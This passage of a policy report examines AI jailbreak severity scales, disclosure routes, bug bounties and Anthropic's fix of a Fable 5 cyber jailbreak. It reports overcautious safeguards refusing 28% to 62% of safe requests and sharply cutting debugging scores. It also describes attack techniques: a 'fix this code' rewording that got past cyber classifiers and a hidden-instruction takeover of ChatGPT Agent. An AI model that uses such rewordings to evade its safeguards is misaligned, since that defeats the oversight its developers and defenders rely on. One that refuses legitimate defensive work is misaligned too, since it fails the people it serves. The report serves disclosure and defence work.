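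The main argument for Anthropic's approach is that blocking what attackers can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Saebo and colleagues also cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. When the company tried to respond, leading AI agents refused to help with critical defensive work, so its staff switched to open-weight models.

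But the approach could let developers use one another's weak safeguards to excuse their own. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a simple jailbreak works on each. If "existing tools" include the other company's jailbroken model, neither jailbreak has any capability gain, even though together they give attackers something new. Anthropic counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as existing tools but doesn't say whether these include jailbroken models. Companies could avoid the problem by comparing a jailbroken model with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

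### What the scale leaves out

The CJS scale covers only cyber risks, so a jailbreak that got a model to help with both hacking and biological weapons would get a level only for the hacking. The four axes might work in biology, but raters would find it harder to establish what an attacker could already do, because testers can't make a weapon to see whether the instructions work, whereas they can safely run an exploit on an isolated computer.

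Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where people use the model. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. A developer cannot know every product that contains its model, so deployers would have to adjust the level themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most will not, just as most companies did not make the adjustments that CVSS scores required.

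The same article questions whether companies should own a scale that rates their own products. The draft does not require an outside rater, so in the Amazon case Anthropic would probably have judged for itself whether the gain was zero. However, the developer knows its model and safeguards best, so its ratings are useful if outsiders can check the evidence.

### Rival scales and the position in late 2026

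Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to move to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and also covers problems such as data poisoning and agents that act against their users' intentions. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The companies would still have influence there, because the founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS, but they would share control with government agencies and others.

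0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a severity scale called JEF. It runs from 0 to 10, like CVSS, and 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* cites the common language that CVSS gave security researchers as a reason for building it. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique scores higher if it affects more models and companies, works on more subjects, or produces more dangerous output. The CJS scale has no axis for the number of companies whose models are affected. JEF also covers subjects other than hacking, and one of its tests checks answers for instructions on weaponizing anthrax.

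The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) mainly compares models. Its testers sent eight open-weight systems the same prompts with and without jailbreaks, across eleven types of hazard. Automated judges, calibrated against human ratings, scored the answers for "legitimization" and "enablement". The scores could help a company choose a model, but they would be less useful for deciding how urgently to respond to a new jailbreak.

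None of these scales has become the common standard that Anthropic wanted. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic still described the CJS scale on its website as an early draft, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to have published any ratings that use it. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the name of the top CJS level, but the statement includes no CJS score and does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels.

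## To whom findings are reported, and in what order

Researchers who find faults in ordinary software follow a settled routine called coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the party that can fix the fault and publish only after it has had time to act. People who find jailbreaks in AI models have no equally settled routine. In June 2026, no public rule specified whether Amazon's researchers should go to Anthropic or the government first.

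### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Suppose a researcher notices that she can read other customers' invoices in an online shop by changing a number in the page's address. She writes privately to the shop's security staff, who confirm they have received her report. They reproduce the fault, which confirms that the report is genuine and helps them see how many pages it affects. Once they have corrected the code, she and the shop publish an account on an agreed date. Other shops can then check their own sites for the same mistake.

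Two international standards describe how a company should handle reports of faults in its products. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the company deals with outsiders, such as how it receives reports and what it publishes about a fault. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, co-wrote both. Companies follow the standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

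Governments encourage the practice. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint advice on how companies should work with outside researchers (Sivesind, 2026, *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*). According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the advice includes wording for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

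Without a deadline, a company could put off publication forever. The best-known deadline comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It gives the companies it contacts 90 days, and publishes anyway if they miss the deadline. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

When a flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the companies and arranges a common publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that CERT/CC has done this since 1988, and they want something similar for AI. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

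### Why jailbreaks fit the routine badly

An online shop can remove a fault by correcting its code, but training a classifier against a jailbreak usually makes the attack work less often. Anthropic says its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Because some attempts could still get through, there was no obvious point when publishing the technique would have become safe.

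Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme partly because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique in Amazon's report, which supports their view for narrow jailbreaks but is little evidence about universal ones.

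A 90-day wait may also be too long for a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks need no special equipment or access, so other people may well be trying similar prompts. If, for example, there were a 1% chance each day that an attacker would find the same trick, the chance of one finding it within 90 days would be about 60%. A developer that runs its own model can also change the safeguards for every user at once, while a software maker has to wait for customers to install an update.

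The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If a tester reports it to only one developer and publishes it once that developer has a fix, attackers can use it against the other companies' models. For this reason, *Policy Pulse* argued in May 2026 that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

A jailbreak is also harder to reproduce. If one works 2% of the time and the developer's staff try it 20 times, there is a 67% chance that every try fails (0.98^20), and the staff may close a genuine report as mistaken. They need to know how many tries the finder made and exactly what she tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which people can use in several versions, with or without extended reasoning, through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms have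 a field only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box.

A finding may also be something the developer allows. Anthropic does not count getting Claude to reveal its standing instructions as a security problem, because the company publishes them. With Fable 5, a tester who gets past a classifier may reach only work inside the safety margin, which Anthropic considers probably harmless. The company took this view of Amazon's finding.

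The evidence for some findings is itself dangerous or illegal. Someone who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may commit a crime by keeping the pictures or attaching them to a report. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave reporters guidance on this.

### One report for several developers

The 12 reporting systems belong to AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three accept anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know these systems existed, or could not tell which one applied to a particular flaw.

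Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard report forms, rules for testers and coordination centres that pass reports to everyone affected. Organisations would subscribe to the subjects that concern them. Meta, for example, might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build this. Suppose a tester finds a role play that gets three companies' models to explain how to make a poison. At present she would have to find and complete a separate form for each company that has one. In FLARE-AI she first answers a few questions about the kind of flaw and whether it has already caused harm. Her answers determine which fields appear next, and at least six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send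 it to several recipients.

The form's developers had to balance testers' wish for a short form with report recipients' wish for enough detail to act on. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had security researchers try the form on flaws the researchers had already found.

One recipient is CERT/CC, whose staff review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard reference for a publicly known software flaw, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem.

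*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the flaw-reporting system on 1 July, when it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. A wider network would save testers work, but a good report of a universal jailbreak also contains the instructions for using it, so each new recipient increases the risk of a leak.

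### Legal protection for testers

A tester who tries to get weapons instructions from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour can protect her, but often only while she tests what the company's programme covers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. But many policies leave out jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the protection may not clearly apply in such cases.

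In *Executive Order 14409*, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The order contains no exemption for good-faith testers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not stop a company from closing a tester's account or suing her.

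### Bug bounties and their exclusions

Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Of the policies that dealt with AI, 90% accepted reports about attackers copying a model and 71% accepted reports about prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports about jailbreaks. Yet most of the real incidents the researchers compared with these policies involved harmful content, which jailbreaks often cause.

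The largest developers differ widely. The table follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August 2026.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; publication once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, CBRN weapons | Bounty for accepted researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
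| OpenAI, CBRN weapons | Bounty for accepted researchers | Confidentiality covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback and legal forms inside the product | No way to track a report |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | No stated procedure |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None described |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included partly redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A tester in his position had no further official step to take, though his case does not show how the company treats other reports.

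Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage replies, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this explains xAI's silence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to permanent confidentiality. A temporary agreement stops attackers from learning a technique before the developer has blocked it, but a permanent one can also hide how often a company's safeguards fail and how long repairs take. It may even prevent a tester from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. They would let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and tell governments and other affected developers earlier.

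Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks comes closer to this, because testers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why it is more open than the company's weapons programme. The timing supports them, since Anthropic announced it on the day the export controls ended. Safety is also a reason for the difference, because software makers can repair a flaw after it is published, but nobody can withdraw a published recipe for a nerve agent.

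The cyber programme pays nothing, although Anthropic has argued that a lack of well-paid ways to report jailbreaks could tempt people to sell them on the black market. Amazon's bounty for Nova pays, but it covers Amazon's own models and products.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI support both programmes that pay for reports and those that only accept them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the two bodies saw the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as potentially useful for keeping safeguards effective after release. Professional Security reported that they also drafted principles for both kinds of programme.

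Established testers often report findings to developers without a formal programme. Before publishing its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI sent leading developers an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, had numerous universal jailbreaks. The public version leaves out details that would help someone repeat the attacks. FAR.AI could share the report this way because it already knew people at the companies. Gleave says developers still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to act.

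### What companies tell one another

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and agreed in March 2025 to share information about serious AI risks. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as known attackers, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes. For example, OpenAI could use a jailbreak it received from Anthropic to train a filter, but not to advertise its own model as safer.

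Competitors need such limits, partly because competition law restricts what they may discuss. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this helped them improve their models' safety. It doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, the typical delay or an example of a resulting fix, so outsiders cannot judge how well the exchange works. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers whose models Microsoft and Amazon host are not members. The forum plans to try sharing with some other companies.

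Nothing public shows whether Amazon's technique for Fable 5 reached the other members this way. Working together on Anthropic's severity scale does not oblige companies to tell one another about jailbreaks.

### What governments learn, and when

The June executive order gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The White House announced the voluntary clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. CNA's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that AI developers will use it to share information with companies that run essential services. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials would not name the companies involved.

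If three banks use AI to examine the same open-source program and find the same flaw, the volunteers who maintain it might receive three unchecked reports unless someone coordinates them. The government's Gold Eagle programme is meant to confirm the flaw, combine the reports and help get a repair to everyone who needs it. It contacts the affected software makers through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

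The order describes a clearinghouse for software flaws and does not mention jailbreaks. Gold Eagle did not exist in early June, but even if it had, it would have had no new flaw to pass on, because Amazon's researchers had reportedly used only known or planted flaws.

Anthropic has promised to fill part of this gap. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify" the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards for them to test. The promise does not define "quickly" or "significant", and no other company has to follow it.

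The EU has binding reporting duties, but they concern incidents that have already happened. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring or medicine, must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code that accompanies the act gives them between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

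California also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A jailbreak that only a red team has used would probably not count as an incident under EU or California rules, because nobody has been harmed. If a criminal used the same jailbreak to shut down a hospital, the developer might have to report the incident within days.

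The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep the two kinds of communication separate. It argues that companies would share less if a voluntary warning could trigger a formal investigation. Its members have an interest in light regulation, but the concern is reasonable, because officials who hear only about confirmed disasters learn too late to prevent them.

### One finding from discovery to publication

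Suppose a cloud company's red team finds a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to look for software flaws and write exploits. One of the flaws it finds was previously unknown and affects a widely used open-source program. The team now has two things to report: the jailbreak, which Anthropic can block, and the flaw, which only the program's maintainers can repair.

| Recipient | Who reports, and by when | Rule or custom |
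|---|---|---|
| Host's security managers | Red team, probably the same day | Company procedure |
| Anthropic | Host, through HackerOne or a direct contact; no public deadline | Custom, unless a contract requires it |
| Maintainers of the open-source program | Host, directly or through CERT/CC or Gold Eagle; often 90 days before publication | Custom |
| US government | Anthropic, "quickly" if the jailbreak is significant | Voluntary promise |
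| Other developers | Host or Anthropic, through the Frontier Model Forum or directly; no public deadline | Voluntary agreement |
| Regulators in the EU and California | Anthropic, usually within 15 days, if a qualifying incident occurs | Legal duty |
| Host's customers | Host; no common deadline | Custom or contract |
| The public | Host, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Condition of Anthropic's programme |

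Anthropic says it is creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It does not promise to answer less serious reports within a fixed time.

A host could wait months to report the jailbreak without breaking any published rule in the table. The delay could also make it impossible to find out whether somebody else had used the jailbreak first, because Fable 5 prompts on Bedrock are retained for only 30 days.

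If the host published the technique before Anthropic had a fix, it would also raise the technique's discoverability score and could make its own finding more severe.

### Developer first or government at once

In June 2026, the government ordered export controls a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the Fable finding with officials. It is unclear whether Anthropic had been told by then, so the episode is weak evidence about who should be told first. But it does show how quickly the government can act when senior officials receive a finding before anyone has agreed how serious it is.

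The developer should hear first because it can do more about the problem. Anthropic could change Fable's classifiers and search its records for earlier uses of the technique, but officials would need its help to do either. The US government follows this order with some of its own findings. CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. CAISI combined them with a hidden instruction to the agent and could take control of a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI put fixes in place within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Part of that attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which are usually quicker to repair than a jailbreak.

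There are good reasons to tell the government too. Officials may know that a hostile group is looking for such a technique, and they can warn hospitals or banks. They also act as a check on a developer that plays down its own faults. Anthropic reportedly saw little to fix in June, and it announced a new classifier only after the order. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, the company might have left the technique unblocked. On the public evidence, that would not have been very dangerous, but the same attitude to a more serious jailbreak could be.

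Three days' notice would probably have been enough for Anthropic to try the flaws on other models, though not to finish the classifier. Officials could then have considered the test results before deciding on export controls. At the 1% daily chance assumed earlier, waiting would have added about a 3% chance that an attacker found the trick. That risk would be worth taking for a finding that weaker models could reproduce, but much harder to accept for a universal jailbreak that gave attackers new abilities.

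Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse notify the affected developers and governments at the same time, under an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix. This would stop a company from burying a report, and would stop a host with competing models from giving officials its version before the developer had seen the evidence. But an embargo restricts publication. In June the technique had not become public, and the trouble came from a government order.

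Simultaneous notice would work better if CAISI first reproduced the finding and compared it with what other models can do. CAISI already knew Fable's safeguards, and it later published an assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of that model's release. A first check of one narrow jailbreak should take less time. The president could still act before his own government's experts finished, since no voluntary procedure can bind him.

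For a finding like Amazon's, the host should tell the developer at once and CAISI within a day or two. The report should include the prompts, the number of attempts and any comparison with other models. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, or if it exposes abilities that no other available model has, the host should tell both immediately. If a developer does not answer within a few days, as happened to Barton-Cooper, the host should also go to the government.

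Telling the developer first achieves less when a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded. The companies that host those copies, and the people who defend systems an attacker might target, would need the warning just as soon.

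## How a finding is fixed and the fix tested

A developer or host that has confirmed a jailbreak can respond in six main ways. The table shows how fast each one works and whether a host can use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

| Action | Rough speed | Can the host do it alone? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | No | May change behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak |
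| Change the developer's classifier | Days or weeks | No | Often more false alarms |
| Add a filter on the host's platform | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained filter | Yes | Protects only that platform |
| Limit access | Hours | Yes, for its own customers | Shuts out legitimate users |
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | At once, if the switch already exists | Yes, if its own filter can flag them | Weaker answers |
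| Withdraw the model | Hours | Yes, from its own platform | Everyone there loses the model |

The speeds are estimates, but the Fable 5 case fits them. The model was withdrawn less than five hours after the formal order, while developing a new classifier and agreeing on it with officials took 18 days.

### Retraining, classifiers and host filters

Retraining changes the weights, so the model itself learns to refuse. But training against one kind of request can change how the model handles others, so the developer has to repeat many earlier tests. Retraining may also fix the problem only partly. Google's retraining of Gemini made hidden-instruction attacks less successful but did not stop them.

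A classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can retrain it without changing the model's weights. SC Media reported that Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages. The first checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse, and the second uses another classifier. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated red-teaming tools.

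A cloud host normally can't see a closed model's activations, so its own filter must rely on the text of requests and answers. Amazon's technique shows how little the text may reveal. According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. AWS could have blocked the phrase "fix this code" on Bedrock within hours, but programmers make that request all the time, and an attacker could write "repair this file" instead.

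A host has one more option with an open-weight model, because it can retrain the copy it runs.

### The fallback to Opus 4.8

Either Anthropic's servers or the customer's own software can switch a blocked cyber request to Opus 4.8, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with a document somebody else wrote.

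Fable 5 now notifies users when it downgrades an answer. At launch, Anthropic lowered the quality of some answers about training advanced language models without telling the user, but it made the downgrade visible after complaints, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The notice keeps programmers from assuming that the stronger model checked their code, but it also shows attackers which prompts failed. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the presence or absence of a refusal probably leaks information.

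A fallback prevents harm only if the weaker model can't do the same damage. When Anthropic compared the two models, Opus 4.8 had matched Fable on the work in Amazon's report, so sending those requests to Opus did little to hinder an attacker unless Opus's own safeguards blocked the requests. The fallback is more useful for harder tasks that Fable can do and Opus can't.

### What the 99% figure covers

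Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure covers only that technique, so a different jailbreak might get past the classifier every time. Anthropic also says that when the classifier misses a case, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made, how much it varied the wording, or whether it tested the classifier on prompts it had not used for training. Even if every attempt fails, testers need about 300 independent attempts to say with 95% confidence that a fix blocks more than 99% of such attempts.

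Anthropic reported a favourable verdict from CAISI, which is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole. But the old safeguards got the same verdict and had failed to block Amazon's technique, so the verdict does not show how much the new classifier added.

Amazon also took part, although the two companies describe its role differently. Anthropic says that Amazon helped review the report and the evidence, and that Anthropic itself trained the classifier while working closely with the government. In her 30 June post, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, said Amazon's AI Red Team had helped improve the protections, but did not explain whether the team supplied attack prompts, tried to break the new classifier, or both.

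Herzog did not give test results or say whether the researchers who found the jailbreak belonged to the AI Red Team, though people who know an attack well are good candidates to test a fix for it. She describes the work as unfinished because companies will need new guardrails as they learn how well the current ones work.

### The safety margin

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score 70 or more. If the company blocks everything from 40 up, the requests between 40 and 70, which are probably harmless, form a safety margin. A trick that lowers every score by 20 points lets through a request that scored 55, but the classifier still blocks a dangerous one that scored 80. This is why Anthropic considered a jailbreak minor if it reached only the margin, as it believed Amazon's did.

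The margin includes some of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Ordinary debugging can also fall within the margin by mistake.

Blocking this band also blocks many harmless requests, because harmful requests are rare. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones.

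| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 19,980 |
| Let through | 10 | 979,020 |

The classifier blocks about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the company widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but also flags 5% of harmless ones, it blocks nine more harmful requests and 29,970 more harmless ones. That is 3,330 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request blocked. This trade-off may be reasonable if the harmful request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if it would have produced something available in any tutorial.

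For the original Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false-alarm rate. The figure is also an average across all users, so a security engineer might see several fallbacks a day while a lawyer sees none.

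### What the fix cost programmers

Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms it expected from the new classifier. BridgeMind, a benchmark project, reran its programming tests the day after Fable 5 returned. The blog Rentier Digital reports that the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and the score for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) from 73.6 to 38.4.

Only three of the 12 TypeScript debugging tasks reached Fable 5. The other nine went to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero. A real user would have received an answer from Opus 4.8, so the scores exaggerate the loss of usefulness. They also can't be a simple average of the 12 tasks on a 100-point scale, because even three perfect answers and nine zeros would average only 25.0.

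The share of tasks sent to Opus 4.8 is more informative. It was 75%, but with only 12 tasks the true rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%.

Some evaluators had run into fallbacks before the shutdown. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. But BridgeMind's earlier debugging score of 86.2 suggests that few of its tasks had triggered a fallback, so the new classifier probably caused most of the drop.

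### How to retest a fix

Testers first repeat the original attack on the new version many times, since a handful of failures proves little.

They then add the attack to their regression tests, a collection of old attacks that they run on every new version. A fault can return when the developer retrains the model or loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms.

Resisting old attacks is only a minimum requirement. The Hacker News reported that an outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful cyber requests, each made in a single message, and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the requests. But within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers succeeded with an ordinary request followed by several manual steps.

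Testers therefore also need to try variants. Variants of "fix this code" might use another programming language, split a file across several messages, or ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired version. The engineers who build the fix should not see all the variants in advance, just as Amazon's Nova trainers did not see the Chatterbox prompts.

To check whether a fix has made the model less useful, testers need harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as debugging a login page or reading a server's logs. A random sample of everyday requests would miss the problem, because most have nothing to do with security. Testers run the same harmless requests on the old and new versions and compare the false alarms. They should also check the quality of the answers, since a weaker model may have written some of them.

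Anthropic described a similar process when it changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier and checked that it still identified harmful content, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

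Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 itself and also used outside testers. Its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says the company commissioned tests from two organisations, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. The announcement does not report how well Amazon's technique worked against the new version.

### Moussouris's prediction and the later versions

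Moussouris had expected any fix to fail or to hurt defenders, because the prompts that worked were defensive requests. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn noted that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris wrote that her warning had come true, because routine coding and debugging are what defenders do every day. She added that most organisations would never qualify for the less restricted Mythos.

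BridgeMind's results and Anthropic's admission support her claim about the downsides of the first fix. The 99% figure counts against her claim that no meaningful fix was possible, but less than it seems, because Opus 4.8 could do what Amazon's report had demonstrated. The fix was useful mainly as a precaution in case the same technique worked on harder flaws.

Fable's cyber safeguards have since become less intrusive, by Anthropic's measurements. Users of the programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the change addressed a major complaint from developers, some of whom wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

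In early tests of Fable 5.2 in November, cyber blocks fell by about another 60%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Combining the two reductions would take 100 interventions down to about 16, but this is only a rough estimate because the earlier figure covers sessions in Claude Code and the later one covers blocks across three products.

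Part of the September reduction came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic had already permitted with Claude Opus 5 in July. The classifiers still block penetration testing, writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic would probably now allow most of what Amazon's researchers did in June. A regression test based on their report should no longer count the search for flaws as a failure, but should still count the exploit as one.

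Anthropic also described the September change as 60% fewer false positives, which is different from 60% fewer interventions. Fable 5's classifiers had deliberately blocked some searches for flaws, and those blocks ended because the rules changed, not because the classifiers became more accurate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, before the June fix. This is despite a wider safety margin, which Anthropic added because the new model is more capable. If the comparison is accurate, Anthropic had more than made up for the extra false positives by September, at least on average. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

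The number of interventions is a very poor measure of how well the safeguards stop attacks. In the example with 1,000,000 requests, a classifier that stopped catching any harmful requests would block only 5% fewer requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but outsiders would need the success rates of the same attacks on both versions to check this.

Anthropic also gives its enterprise customers access to the less restricted model, Mythos 5.2, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. These customers do not have to join the verification programme for security professionals. This partly answers Moussouris's complaint about access, but it does not help volunteer open-source maintainers who have no enterprise contract.

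Moussouris was right about the immediate drawback of the fix. The later figures suggest this drawback was not permanent, but Anthropic reduced it partly by allowing work she had said the company should not block.
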